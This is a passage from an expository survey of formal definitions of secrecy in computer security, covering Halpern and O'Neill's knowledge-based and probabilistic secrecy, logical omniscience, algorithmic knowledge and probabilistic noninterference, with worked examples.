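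No procedure can accept exactly the secure programs, because it would also have to solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. O'Neill and colleagues instead give typing rules that label each variable high or low and prohibit, among other things, any output to Lucy that depends on a high variable. They prove that every program that follows the rules is secure. The rules were designed for programs without interaction but need almost no change to handle it. They also reject some secure programs, including the late one, whose output to Lucy depends on what Heidi typed.

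### Why determinism makes strategies unnecessary

Clark and Hunt noticed that all the troublesome examples combine interaction with randomness. They proved that for deterministic programs, it is enough to consider users who list their inputs in advance and supply the next one whenever the program requests input. If no two lists for Heidi can produce a difference that Lucy could see, then no two strategies can either.

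A deterministic program and a user with a fixed strategy can produce only one run. Heidi may choose each input in response to what she has just seen, but she could have predicted everything she would see and so listed all her inputs beforehand. That list produces the same run as the strategy.

If the exclusive-or machine uses the fixed sequence 1, 1, 0, 1 instead of random bits, Heidi can still send 1011 by typing 0110, but she no longer needs to look at the bits and can type from a list prepared in advance. If the list is 0111 instead, Lucy sees 1010. Each list produces a different sequence on Lucy's screen, so a test that uses only prepared lists detects the leak. When the bits are random, any list may produce any of the sixteen sequences, so Heidi can signal only by choosing what to type after she sees each bit.

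The proof has to allow for Lucy reacting too. Suppose that two strategies for Heidi lead Lucy to see different things, and that Lucy's later inputs depend on what she has seen. Clark and Hunt give Lucy the same list of inputs in both runs, taken from the first. Until the two runs first look different to her, her strategy would have chosen those inputs anyway, so the list and the strategy can disagree only after the leak has happened.

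The theorem is useful in practice because many programs are deterministic, and lists are much easier to reason about than strategies. It also explains why nobody needed nondeducibility on strategies for the machines that Goguen and Meseguer had in mind.

Cassez and colleagues report that nondeducibility on inputs and nondeducibility on strategies are also equivalent in asynchronous systems, where an agent may not know how many actions another agent has performed. This can't be true of every system without a clock, because the early program has no clock and the two definitions disagree about it. They probably disagree because the program waits for Heidi before each output to Lucy, which keeps the two users in step as a clock would.

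Modelling users as strategies also has limits. Clark and Hunt describe a program that reads a bit from Heidi, then randomly chooses between that bit and 1. If the result is 1, the program shows Lucy a 0; otherwise it loops forever. The program satisfies their definition, because Lucy may see a 0 whichever bit Heidi typed. But if Lucy could tell that the program would never respond, she would know that Heidi had typed a 0.

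A strategy also always supplies an input when the program asks for one, but people and other programs may not. Consider a program that reads a bit from Heidi, ignores it, and shows Lucy a 1. It is secure if Heidi always answers. If she can choose not to, Lucy learns from the 1 that Heidi typed something. *Securing interactive programs* (2012) drops the assumption that users always answer and lets a policy treat the presence of a message and its content as separate secrets. This matters most when several programs run at once, because leaks about whether an input arrived can then add up to a leak of the whole secret.

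## Secrecy as what an observer does not know, 1995–2008

Most of the definitions so far describe a system by a record of its inputs and outputs. That record omits a high user's plan to signal, and it poorly represents whether users know the time. Halpern and O'Neill therefore used a richer model, in which an agent's state can include anything the agent has access to, such as keys, past messages, a plan or a clock reading. They first published their definitions in 2002, in *Proceedings 15th IEEE Computer Security Foundations Workshop CSFW-15*, where they described secrets as facts that low agents must never know, and a journal version followed in 2008.

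### Runs, points and information sets

The model comes from the study of distributed systems, in which machines cooperate by sending messages and no machine sees everything. Halpern and Moses, in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, viewed communication as changing what the machines know. Halpern and O'Neill use a version called the runs-and-systems framework, which comes from *Reasoning About Knowledge* by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995).

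At any moment each agent is in a local state, which contains all the information the agent has. The global state consists of every agent's local state and the state of the environment, which covers anything else that matters, such as a random bit that nobody has seen yet. A run describes one complete execution by giving the global state at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point is a run together with a time, and a system is the set of all possible runs. A program or protocol usually determines this set. Halpern and O'Neill admit that working out the runs is not always straightforward, but they think the effort is useful because the modeller has to decide which features of the system matter.

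Lucy's information set at a point contains every point that she cannot tell apart from it. In symbols,

K_L(r, m) = the set of points (r′, m′) at which Lucy's local state is the same as at (r, m).

Lucy knows a fact at a point if the fact is true at every point in her information set there, and she considers it possible if it is true at one or more of them. This is the possible-worlds notion of knowledge, with points as the worlds. Because a point includes a time, Lucy can be unsure of both the time and what has happened.

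Suppose, for example, that Heidi holds one bit that never changes and Lucy sees nothing of it. If the system runs for two steps, it has four points.

| Point | Heidi's bit | Time |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 |

The information sets depend on whether the two of them have a clock.

| | Lucy's information sets | Heidi's information sets |
|---|---|---|
| No clock | {a, b, c, d} | {a, b} and {c, d} |
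| Shared clock | {a, c} and {b, d} | {a}, {b}, {c} and {d} |

### Total secrecy and the clock

Halpern and O'Neill's strongest definition is total secrecy. Heidi maintains total secrecy with respect to Lucy if every information set of Lucy's has a point in common with every information set of Heidi's:

K_L(r, m) ∩ K_H(r′, m′) ≠ ∅, for all points (r, m) and (r′, m′).

A state of Lucy's and a state of Heidi's have a common point if there is a situation in which Lucy is in the first while Heidi is in the second. If every such pair of states has a common point, then whatever Lucy has seen, she cannot rule out any state that Heidi could ever be in.

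Without a clock, the example satisfies this definition, because Lucy's only information set contains every point. With a shared clock, it fails, because Lucy's information set at time 1 is {b, d}, which shares no point with Heidi's set {a}. Lucy still knows nothing about the bit, but she can rule out that Heidi is in the state "bit 0, time 0", because time 0 has passed.

Every system with a shared clock fails total secrecy for the same reason. Total secrecy fails even if the clock is approximate, because Lucy can still rule out states that occur only in the distant past or future. In the example, it fails only if both users know the time. If only Lucy had a clock, Heidi's state would be the same at both times, and total secrecy would hold.

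Protecting only part of Heidi's state, as f-secrecy does, solves the problem only for some choices of f. If f is the bit alone, the example satisfies f-secrecy even with the clock, because each of Lucy's two information sets contains a point where the bit is 0 and one where it is 1. But if Heidi types a bit at every step and f is the list of everything she has typed, the length of the list gives the time, so Lucy can rule out every list of the wrong length. The definition therefore has to allow for time separately.

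Halpern and O'Neill treat f-secrecy as ordinary secrecy for an invented agent whose whole local state is the value of f, so their theorems about secrecy apply to f-secrecy too. They can also combine several agents into one by pooling their local states.

### Two ways to allow for time

Run-based secrecy compares runs instead of points. For every state that Lucy could be in and every state that Heidi could be in, some run must pass through both, though not necessarily at the same time. The example meets this condition even with the clock. The run in which Heidi's bit is 0 passes through Heidi's state at time 0 and Lucy's state at time 1.

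Synchronous secrecy still compares points, but it allows Lucy to know the time. In a system with a shared clock, it requires that

K_L(r, m) ∩ K_H(r′, m) ≠ ∅, for all runs r and r′ and every time m.

This definition differs from total secrecy only in that both information sets belong to the same time m. The example also satisfies it, since {a, c} intersects both {a} and {c}, and {b, d} intersects both {b} and {d}.

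Synchronous secrecy is a special case of a more general scheme. For each point, the modeller specifies a set of points, and at that point Lucy must not be able to rule out any state that Heidi is in anywhere in the set. Including every point gives total secrecy, and including only the points at the current time gives synchronous secrecy. If users know the time only to within one step, the modeller can include the points at most one step away. At time 5, Lucy may then rule out states that Heidi is in only before time 4 or after time 6. Earlier definitions had mostly assumed either a perfect shared clock or none, and Halpern and O'Neill believe that any definition for the cases in between will need something like this scheme.

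Halpern and O'Neill consider run-based secrecy much more reasonable than total secrecy, though still very strong. But without a clock, it can permit an obvious leak. Suppose that in every run Heidi is busy for a while and then stops, and that a light on Lucy's screen comes on the moment Heidi stops. Every run passes through all the states that either of them can be in, so run-based secrecy holds. Yet Lucy can tell from the light whether Heidi is busy now. Total secrecy fails here, as it should if Heidi wants to hide what she is doing at the moment. Run-based secrecy only hides whether Heidi is ever in a given state during the run.

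### When agents forget

An agent has perfect recall if its current local state determines the sequence of local states it has been through. The sequence leaves out immediate repetitions, because an agent without a clock may not know how long it stayed in one state. Halpern and O'Neill prove that synchronous and run-based secrecy are equivalent if both agents have perfect recall and a shared clock.

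If run-based secrecy holds, then for any state Lucy could be in at time 5 and any state Heidi could be in at time 5, some run passes through both. Each state includes the clock reading, so the run passes through both at time 5. The two states therefore occur together at the same point, as synchronous secrecy requires.

Now suppose that synchronous secrecy holds, and choose a state that Lucy can be in at time 5 and a state that Heidi can be in at time 3. In some run, Heidi is in her chosen state at time 3 and reaches some later state by time 5. Synchronous secrecy guarantees a point at time 5 where Heidi is in this later state and Lucy is in her chosen state. Because Heidi remembers her past states, her state at time 5 determines her state at time 3. The run through this point therefore passes through both chosen states. If Lucy's state is the earlier one, the argument relies on Lucy's memory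 instead.

The result means that if both agents have perfect recall, synchronous secrecy protects Heidi's past and future states as well as her current one, even though it seems to protect only the current one.

The two definitions can disagree if either agent forgets. Both ways this can happen appear in a single system, where one agent sees a bit at time 0 and forgets it by time 1, when the other agent sees it.

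| Time | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sees the bit | Has seen nothing |
| 1 | Has forgotten the bit | Sees the bit |

Suppose Lucy is the first agent and Heidi the second. At time 0 Lucy knows which bit Heidi will receive, but Heidi has not received it yet, so Heidi's current state contains nothing for Lucy to find out. By time 1 Heidi has the bit, but Lucy has forgotten it. Synchronous secrecy therefore holds at both times, but run-based secrecy fails because no run passes through both a state in which Lucy sees a 0 and a state in which Heidi has a 1.

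If Heidi is the first agent, she reads the bit and destroys her copy before Lucy sees the bit. Synchronous secrecy holds again because the bit is no longer part of Heidi's state when Lucy learns it, even though destroying the original does not undo a leak. Run-based secrecy correctly fails in both cases.

Halpern and O'Neill conclude that one should assume agents remember everything when proving secrecy, instead of relying on them to forget important facts when secrecy requires it. Nearly all models of security had assumed perfect memory, usually implicitly.

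### Facts that depend on one agent

The definitions so far compare sets of points, but people usually think of a secret as a fact that someone must not know. Halpern and O'Neill's central theorem connects these two views.

A fact is local to Heidi if its truth depends only on her local state. "Heidi's bit is 1" is local to Heidi. "Heidi's bit equals Lucy's bit" is not, unless Heidi can see Lucy's bit. Equivalently, a fact is local to Heidi if she always knows whether it is true. Call a fact non-trivial if it is false at some point in the system. The theorem for total secrecy is then:

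Heidi maintains total secrecy with respect to Lucy if and only if Lucy never knows any non-trivial fact that is local to Heidi.

Under total secrecy, Lucy never knows a non-trivial fact that is local to Heidi. Because the fact is non-trivial, it is false in at least one of Heidi's states. Lucy's information set always includes a point where Heidi is in that state, so Lucy always considers it possible that the fact is false.

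Conversely, suppose total secrecy fails. Then at some point, Lucy's information set contains no point where Heidi is in a certain state s. The fact "Heidi is not in state s" is local to Heidi, and non-trivial because Heidi is sometimes in s. It is true throughout Lucy's information set, so Lucy knows it. This step needs a logic that can express facts about any of Heidi's states, so Halpern and O'Neill state the theorem for every way of assigning meanings to the logic's basic statements.

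The restriction to non-trivial facts leaves out what Lucy can work out from the machine's design alone, and the restriction to local facts lets her know things about herself.

The theorem also explains why the clock was a problem. If Heidi has a clock, then "it is later than time 0" is local to Heidi, because she always knows whether it is true. Total secrecy therefore forbids Lucy to know it. Synchronous secrecy lets Lucy know a fact local to Heidi if it holds in every state that Heidi could be in at the current time.

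Run-based secrecy requires that if a fact local to Heidi is true anywhere in the system, Lucy always considers it possible that the fact is true at some time in the current run. When the light comes on in the earlier example, Lucy knows that Heidi is not busy. The condition still holds because Lucy thinks Heidi was busy at some time.

Pucella (2004), in *Logic Column 10*, equates confidentiality with the adversary knowing nothing about a piece of confidential data. The word "about" is hard to define, but local facts provide a precise interpretation.

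Stating secrecy in terms of facts also makes the requirement easier to relax, which is useful because most real systems have to release some information. A password checker, for example, reveals that a rejected guess is not the password. Halpern and O'Neill suggest that a designer can start with a requirement that all local facts be secret, then remove the ones the observer is allowed to know.

The designer has to choose carefully which facts an observer, Lucy, may learn, because an agent who knows several facts also knows whatever follows from them. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and each wrong guess reveals one fact of the form "the PIN is not 0000". Each such fact looks harmless, but if the designer permits Lucy to learn all of them, she can work out the PIN after 9,999 wrong guesses. Limiting the number of guesses solves the problem, but it restricts how many facts Lucy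 learns rather than which ones.

Halpern and O'Neill also hoped that software could verify secrecy by checking what each agent knows. However, the theorem covers infinitely many formulas. They thought that checking all of them efficiently would require real advances, but that existing methods might be enough for a designer who wants to protect only a few specific facts.

### Separability as synchronous secrecy

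McLean's separability, which requires every low view to be compatible with every high view, is nearly the same as synchronous secrecy. To compare them, Halpern and O'Neill turn each trace into a run. Each user's local state at time m is the list of what she has typed and seen in the first m steps, so Lucy and Heidi both have perfect recall and can tell the time by counting steps.

A system that satisfies separability also satisfies synchronous secrecy, because if one trace combines Lucy's whole view with Heidi's whole view, its first m steps combine the first m steps of each. Similarly, a system that satisfies generalized noninterference satisfies synchronous f-secrecy, where f is the list of Heidi's inputs so far.

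Synchronous secrecy does not imply separability. The earlier system in which Heidi types 0s forever or 1s forever satisfies synchronous secrecy, because Lucy cannot tell at any finite time what Heidi is typing, but it does not satisfy separability.

The missing trace has Heidi typing 1s forever while Lucy sees 0s forever. Every finite beginning of this trace is possible, because a 1 might still appear on Lucy's screen at the next step. A system is limit closed if it contains every infinite trace whose finite beginnings are all possible. Halpern and O'Neill prove that separability and synchronous secrecy agree on limit-closed systems. Under synchronous secrecy, the first m steps of any low view are compatible with the first m steps of any high view, for every m. Limit closure then ensures that the whole views are compatible.

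The example is not limit closed because it requires that if Heidi types 1s, Lucy will eventually see a 1, but sets no deadline. Nobody can tell at any particular time that this requirement has been violated.

In a system without a clock, a trace is a single sequence of events, each belonging to one user. Lucy's record doesn't change, no matter how much Heidi types. Asynchronous separability requires that every interleaving of Lucy's events from one trace with Heidi's events from another also be a possible trace. This condition implies total secrecy, which is attainable here because nobody has a clock. The converse is again false, and the counterexample points to a limit of the whole approach.

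### Correlations between agents

The counterexample is the system that can send Lucy at most one signal, and only before Heidi has typed anything. It fails asynchronous separability because no trace has Heidi typing before the signal. But it satisfies total secrecy. As before, Lucy learns nothing about Heidi's current state from seeing the signal. She also learns nothing from not seeing it, because Heidi may have typed nothing and the signal may still come.

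Before the signal arrives, Lucy knows that if Heidi has typed anything, the signal will never come. This fact is not local to Heidi, because it also depends on what Lucy will see, so secrecy allows Lucy to know it. Halpern and O'Neill acknowledge that the fact is in a sense about Heidi, and that their definitions protect only information that a local fact can express. They add that they had been unable to construct an example where such a leak is a problem.

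The fact "if Heidi has typed anything, no signal will come from now on" is harmless because it is true at every point in the system. Lucy knows it from the design before she observes anything, and a definition that assumes the observer knows the design cannot forbid her from knowing it.

Correlations that an observer learns by observing can matter more, at least when there are several people to protect. Suppose two committee members each cast a secret vote of 0 or 1, and the machine shows Lucy only the exclusive-or of the votes. Each member maintains total secrecy with respect to Lucy, because each could have voted 0 or 1 whichever bit she sees. But Lucy learns whether they voted the same way, which they may well want to hide.

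The fact is local to neither of them, but it is local to the agent formed by pooling their states. If this combined agent is required to maintain secrecy, the system fails the requirement, as it should. So the framework can handle the case, provided the modeller thinks to protect the two members jointly.

In the signalling system, Heidi's typing affects what Lucy can see by preventing a signal that might otherwise have come. The system therefore would not satisfy a definition of secrecy based on influence, but it satisfies the definition based on knowledge because Lucy can never draw a conclusion about Heidi's state.

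How safe this is depends on probabilities, which the definition ignores. If the signal nearly always came before Lucy had typed ten characters, and she had typed a hundred without seeing it, she would have good reason to suspect that Heidi had typed something. But she could not be certain, so total secrecy would still hold.

The disagreement also disappears under the assumption that the order of the two users' events never matters, meaning that if a trace is possible, so is every reordering that keeps each user's own events in sequence. Halpern and O'Neill prove that total secrecy and asynchronous separability are then equivalent. The signalling system violates this assumption, since the signal may come before Heidi's first input but not after.

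### Observers with limited reasoning

In this framework agents know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know, a problem called logical omniscience. This makes the definitions too strict for most cryptography.

Suppose that Heidi secretly picks two prime numbers and publishes their product, 2,021. The only primes with this product are 43 and 47, so Heidi has picked them at every point in Lucy's information set, and under the definitions above Lucy knows them. The same would be true if the product had 600 digits, even though nobody has a practical way to factor such a number on an ordinary computer. Widely used ciphers depend on this difficulty, but the definitions do not count a message as secret if an observer with unlimited time could decipher it.

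Shannon made the same assumption deliberately. But in practice, a designer also needs a notion of secrecy that distinguishes a cipher breakable in a minute from one that takes longer than the age of the universe to break.

Pucella's *Knowledge and Security* (2013) identifies the analysis of cryptographic protocols, which are rules for exchanging encrypted messages, as the one area of security research that has used epistemic logic explicitly and extensively. The problem therefore arises where researchers most want to use the logic. Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed one response, algorithmic knowledge, in 1994, and Fagin and colleagues also present it in their book. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a fact and the agent's local state and tries to decide whether the fact is true. The agent algorithmically knows the fact if the algorithm answers "Yes". If Lucy's algorithm cannot factor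 large numbers, she does not algorithmically know Heidi's primes, although she knows them in the original sense.

*Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* uses the original kind of knowledge to represent what participants believe can happen in a protocol, and algorithmic knowledge to represent the limits on what an adversary can compute.

A standard example is the adversary that Dolev and Yao described in 1983, who can intercept messages and build new ones but cannot decrypt anything without the key. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* describes an algorithm for this adversary. To decide whether the adversary has a message m, the algorithm uses fixed rules to try to derive m from the intercepted messages and the adversary's initial keys.

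Suppose Heidi sends a message encrypted with one key, then sends that key encrypted with a second key. Lucy intercepts both transmissions. If she started with the second key, she can decrypt the first key and use it to decrypt the message, so the algorithm outputs "Yes". If she started with neither key, no rule applies to what she intercepted, and the algorithm doesn't find the message.

Halpern and O'Neill would apply this to secrecy by keeping the definition in terms of facts and changing the meaning of "know", so that Lucy must not algorithmically know certain facts local to Heidi. The original theorem no longer guarantees that this is equivalent to a condition on information sets, because two agents with the same information can have different algorithms.

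This makes the choice of facts more important. Suppose Heidi encrypts either "yes" or "no", and Lucy cannot decrypt it. If the algorithm starts with ordinary words, it will find that Lucy has both "yes" and "no", because she could have written either word herself. This result does not depend on which word Heidi sent. The fact to protect is "Heidi sent yes", and facts about which messages Lucy has do not express it.

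Lucy may be able to learn this fact without decrypting anything. If anyone can encrypt messages to the same recipient, and the cipher always encrypts a given word the same way, she can encrypt both words herself and see which ciphertext matches. An algorithm that only searches for decryptions would miss this, so the system would count as secure against it but not against one that also compares ciphertexts.

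The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on the choice of algorithm. Total secrecy holds against every possible method of reasoning, whereas a proof that one algorithm never answers "Yes" does not show what a better algorithm could do. The algorithm may also be unreliable. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* notes that an algorithm that answers "Yes" to both a fact and its negation may still describe how an agent with limited resources works.

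A natural improvement is to consider every algorithm that runs in a reasonable time, provided the definition takes into account how often each one succeeds. An algorithm can guess Heidi's key at random and will occasionally be right, so a definition that requires Lucy never to succeed would reject every cipher with a finite number of keys that she can test. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, extended the framework to algorithms that make random choices and may give wrong answers. They treat a "Yes" from such an algorithm as evidence for the fact, whose strength depends on how likely the algorithm is to be wrong.

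## Probabilistic secrecy, 1990–2008

An observer can have overwhelming evidence for a fact without being certain of it. Most of the definitions so far are possibilistic. They depend only on which possibilities the observer can rule out, so they miss leaks like the one through the biased coin. Halpern and O'Neill's cosmic-ray example shows how large such a leak can be.

### The cosmic ray

Alice and Bob sit at separate terminals. At time 1, Bob types a random word from a language of n words. At time 2, a word appears on Alice's screen. With probability 1 − ε, it is Bob's word. With probability ε, a cosmic ray strikes and the system shows Alice a random word instead, which may be the one Bob typed. Bob gets no information about what Alice sees.

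Bob maintains synchronous secrecy with respect to Alice because, whichever word she sees, a ray may have struck and he may have typed any word in the language. But if ε is 0.01, the word on her screen is nearly always the one he typed.

To calculate how much Alice learns, suppose that the language has 1,000 words and she sees "apple".

| Bob typed | Ray struck | Number of runs | Probability of each run | Total |
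|---|---|---|---|---|
| "apple" | No | 1 | 0.99 / 1,000 | 0.00099 |
| "apple" | Yes | 1 | 0.01 / 1,000² | 0.00000001 |
| Another word | Yes | 999 | 0.01 / 1,000² | 0.00000999 |

The totals add up to 0.001, which is the probability that Alice sees "apple". The two rows in which Bob typed "apple" contribute 0.00099001. Alice's probability that he typed it is therefore 0.00099001 / 0.001 = 0.99001, up from 0.001 before she looked. Her probability for each of the other words falls to 0.00001. In general, Alice assigns probability 1 − ε + ε/n to the word she sees and ε/n to every other word.

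The possibilistic definition gives the same result for every ε above zero and a different one when ε is exactly zero, although Alice could hardly tell a ray that never strikes from one that strikes once in a trillion messages.

### Secrecy at a time and over a run

Halpern and O'Neill add probabilities to their framework in two ways. Each agent can have, at each point, a probability measure on her information set, or there can be a single probability measure on the runs of the whole system. Probabilities on runs are often easier to obtain, because a protocol that makes random choices determines them. The probability that a run begins with a given sequence of steps is the product of the probabilities of those steps.

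Write p_a(b) for Alice's probability, when she is in state a, that Bob is in state b. In a system with a shared clock, Bob maintains probabilistic synchronous secrecy with respect to Alice if, at every time m,

p_a(b) = p_a′(b), for all states a and a′ that Alice can be in at m and every state b that Bob can be in at m.

The cosmic-ray system fails at time 2. Alice's probability that Bob has typed "apple" is 0.99001 if she sees "apple" and 0.00001 if she sees anything else.

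Run-based probabilistic secrecy uses the probabilities on runs. It requires that

P(the run passes through b | it passes through a) = P(the run passes through b | it passes through a′),

for all states a and a′ of Alice's and b of Bob's, whenever they occur.

A method that Halpern and Mark Tuttle published in 1993 connects the two. Alice's information set is a set of points, but the probabilities are assigned to runs, so Halpern and Tuttle condition on the set of runs that pass through the information set. If Alice and Bob have a shared clock and perfect recall, the two definitions then agree, as they did without probabilities.

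The method gives Alice probabilities about which run she is on, but not about where on the run she is. If only Heidi has a clock in the earlier system, where she holds one bit for two steps and Lucy sees nothing, then Lucy's information set contains all four points, so Heidi maintains total secrecy. A probabilistic version would need Lucy's probability that Heidi is in the state "bit 0, time 0". Lucy has no such probability, because the probabilities on runs determine how likely the bit is to be 0 but not how likely the time is to be 0. Halpern and O'Neill conclude that probabilistic total secrecy is usually unattainable for this reason alone, even in systems without a shared clock.

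### Independence and symmetry

Suppose that at some time Alice's probability for b is the same number c whatever she has seen. Then c is also the probability of b for someone who knows only the time. That person's probability is the average of Alice's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely she is to be in each state, and an average of equal numbers is the same number. So Alice's state and Bob's state are statistically independent:

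P(a and b) = P(a) × P(b).

This is Shannon's condition that the posterior equals the prior, applied to the states of two agents. Swapping a and b leaves the formula unchanged, so Bob also learns nothing about Alice's state from his own. Probabilistic secrecy is therefore symmetric, like nondeducibility.

The argument assumes that Alice and Bob share one set of probabilities for everything that might happen, and that each agent's own probabilities come from conditioning the shared ones on what that agent knows. Economists call this the common prior assumption.

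Suppose that Heidi and Lucy do not share a common prior, and Heidi sends Lucy the ciphertext from the one-bit cipher. Lucy believes that the key came from a fair coin, but Heidi believes that the key is 0 with probability 0.99. By Lucy's probabilities, the ciphertext reveals nothing about the message, so Heidi maintains secrecy with respect to Lucy. By Heidi's probabilities, the message almost determines what Lucy sees, so Lucy does not maintain secrecy with respect to Heidi.

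If Heidi is right about the coin, her secret depends on Lucy's mistake, and Lucy could read most messages as soon as she corrected it. A definition based on an observer's own probabilities is reliable only if those probabilities are accurate. Probabilities on runs avoid this problem if they describe how the system actually behaves.

For run-based secrecy to be symmetric, the agents must also have either a shared clock or perfect recall. Halpern and O'Neill describe a small system with neither, in which Lucy can be in state X or Y and Heidi in state A or B.

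| Run | Probability | Lucy and Heidi at first | Lucy and Heidi afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/5 | X, A | X, A |
| 2 | 1/5 | X, B | Y, A |
| 3 | 2/5 | Y, A | Y, A |

If Lucy is in X, she may be on run 1 or run 2, and the probability that the run passes through B is (1/5) / (3/5) = 1/3. If she is in Y, she may be on run 2 or run 3, and the probability is again 1/3. Every run passes through A, so Lucy learns nothing about Heidi's states. But Heidi learns something about Lucy's, because in A she gives probability 3/5 to the run passing through X, whereas in B she is certain that it does. The averaging argument fails here because run 2 passes through both X and Y, so Lucy's two states do not divide the runs into separate groups.

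Symmetry was McLean's main objection to nondeducibility, and he saw that independence has the same property. His alternative, which he called the Flow Model, uses time to give information a direction. Let L_t be the values of the low data at time t, and let L_s and H_s be the complete histories of the low and high data before t. A system is secure only if

p(L_t | H_s and L_s) = p(L_t | L_s).

Someone who knows the low history must be able to predict the next low values as accurately as someone who also knows the high history. The formula does not restrict the high data at time t or later, so a high audit file may record what low users did earlier. The cosmic-ray system does not satisfy the formula, because someone who knows Bob's word can predict Alice's screen much better than someone who doesn't.

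### Facts with a constant probability

Total secrecy means that Alice never knows any non-trivial fact local to Bob. Halpern and O'Neill prove a similar theorem for probabilities. Bob maintains probabilistic synchronous secrecy with respect to Alice if and only if, for every fact local to Bob and every time m, Alice assigns the fact the same probability at time m in every run.

The proof relies on Bob's state determining whether a fact local to him is true. Alice's probability for such a fact is therefore the sum of her probabilities for the states in which it is true. If her probability for each state is constant, so is the sum. Conversely, "Bob is in state b" is a fact local to Bob, so if Alice's probability for every such fact is constant, her probability for each of his states is constant, as the definition of secrecy requires.

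This theorem needs no exception for trivial facts, since a fact that is true everywhere has a constant probability of 1. The constant can differ from one time to another. For example, Alice's probability for "Bob has typed a word" goes from 0 at time 0 to 1 at time 1, but she learns this from the clock and the design of the system, not from anything that varies between runs.

The run-based version of the theorem concerns Alice's probability that a fact is true at some time in the run. It requires Bob to have perfect recall, and Halpern and O'Neill's counterexample without perfect recall can be described as follows. Lucy holds a random bit l. Heidi tosses a fair coin to get a bit a, then forgets it and sees a ⊕ l. Each bit that Heidi sees is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever l is, so Heidi maintains run-based probabilistic secrecy. But Lucy's probability that the following fact is true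 at some time depends on l: "Heidi is looking at her first bit and it is 0, or she is looking at her second bit and it is 1". If l is 0, Heidi's two bits are equal, so the fact is certain to be true at some time. If l is 1, it is true at some time only if a is 0, which has probability 1/2.

If Heidi remembered her first bit, her final state would contain both bits and therefore determine l. Run-based secrecy would then fail, as it should.

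### When nobody knows how likely the inputs are

The calculation for Alice assumed that Bob picks every word with the same probability. Any other known probabilities would have led to the same conclusion, but these are often unknown. Halpern and O'Neill point out that teenagers and adults use different words, as do people discussing a film and people having a technical discussion.

They deal with this by treating Bob's choice as an initial step that has no probability. This divides the runs into groups, one for each choice, and each group has its own probabilities. In the group where Bob types "apple", the run without a ray has probability 0.99 and each of the 1,000 runs with a ray has probability 0.00001. These figures depend only on the machine. The system maintains secrecy if secrecy holds for every way of assigning probabilities to the groups, much as Shannon's definition covers every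 prior.

The unmodelled choice need not come first. If a user decides what to type as she goes along, one can treat her strategy for deciding as her initial choice. Michael Rabin and Moshe Vardi argued in the 1980s that one can rearrange any mixture of modelled and unmodelled choices in this way.

The modeller still has to decide what the initial choice is. In the cosmic-ray system, it could be the kind of person typing, with known probabilities for the words each kind uses. Suppose teenagers type a certain slang word with probability 0.01 and adults with probability 0.0001. Alice then sees that word with probability 0.00991 if Bob is a teenager and 0.000109 if he is an adult, so seeing it suggests that he is a teenager. If teenagers and adults typed each word with the same probability, Alice would learn nothing about Bob's age, though she would still learn his word.

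### Evidence without a prior

Without a probability for each choice, Alice cannot calculate a posterior, but she can still have evidence. Halpern and O'Neill explain this with a coin that is either fair or double-headed, where nobody knows how likely each is. The coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, which has probability 1 if it is double-headed and 1/2^1000 if it is fair.

This is very strong evidence that the coin is double-headed, but it does not by itself give a probability for that hypothesis. If the prior probability was α, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of

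α / (α + (1 − α)/2^1000).

Even if α was only one in 10^100, the posterior is almost exactly 1, because 2^1000 is about 10^301. If α was one in 10^400, the coin is still almost certainly fair. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on how probable the tosses are under each hypothesis.

The same idea gives a test for secrecy that needs no prior. Alice obtains no evidence about the initial choices of others if, given her own initial choice, each thing she might observe has the same probability whatever the others chose. The coin and the cosmic-ray system both fail this test. In the cosmic-ray system, Alice sees "apple" with probability 0.99001 if Bob typed it and 0.00001 if he typed any other word. Seeing "apple" multiplies the odds that he typed "apple" rather than any particular other word by 99,001, whatever the prior odds.

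Halpern and O'Neill prove that Alice obtains no evidence exactly when the others' choices are secret from her for every assignment of probabilities in which her own choice is independent of theirs. The proof assumes that the agents share a clock or that Alice has perfect recall. The independence condition is necessary because, if Alice and Bob had agreed beforehand to make the same choice, she would learn his from her own, even if the system did nothing.

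The result is useful for a problem that Benny Chor and colleagues studied in 1998, in which a user wants to look up a database entry without the operator learning which one. The evidence test does not need a probability for each entry the user might want, and there may be no sensible way to assign one.

Suppose two servers each hold a copy of a list of bits. The user picks a random subset of the positions in the list and asks the first server for the exclusive-or of the bits there. She asks the second server for the exclusive-or over the same subset, but with the position she wants added, or removed if it was already there. The exclusive-or of the two answers is the bit she wants, because every other bit cancels out. Whichever position she wants, each server is equally likely to receive any subset, so neither obtains any evidence about her choice. If the servers compared their subsets, however,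 they could identify the position she wants, because it is the only one where the subsets differ. Halpern and O'Neill observe that Chor and colleagues' definition of privacy is a special case of theirs, in which there is one initial choice for each entry.

The evidence test also makes it much easier to extend noninterference to machines that make choices, because comparing the probabilities of Lucy's outputs requires probabilities for the machine's random steps but not for what the users do.

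### Probabilistic noninterference

The exclusive-or machine made it necessary to protect Heidi's strategy, and a strategy is a natural candidate for an unmodelled initial choice. *A Logical Approach to Multilevel Security of Probabilistic Systems* (Gray and Syverson, 1998) uses this idea to develop a definition that Gray had proposed earlier in the 1990s. The setting is a trusted system with Trojan horses on both its high and low sides, which have unlimited computing power and cooperate to pass secrets from high to low. Time advances with the ticks of the best clock that the two sides can share. A tick in which a user types nothing new also counts as an input, because silence can be a signal.

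A strategy may include random choices, so it gives a probability for each possible next input. Heidi's strategy can depend on everything that has happened on every channel, but Lucy's can depend only on what she has typed and seen. They choose their inputs independently at each tick. Without these restrictions, the model would allow them to coordinate outside the system, which no design of the system could prevent.

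Once both strategies are fixed, every event that Lucy can observe has a definite probability. Write P_π,λ for the probabilities when Heidi follows the strategy π and Lucy follows λ. Probabilistic noninterference requires that

For any fixed strategy λ of Lucy's, Heidi's choice of strategy does not change the probability of any event e that Lucy can observe within a finite time. Formally, P_π,λ(e) = P_π′,λ(e) for all strategies π and π′ of Heidi's.

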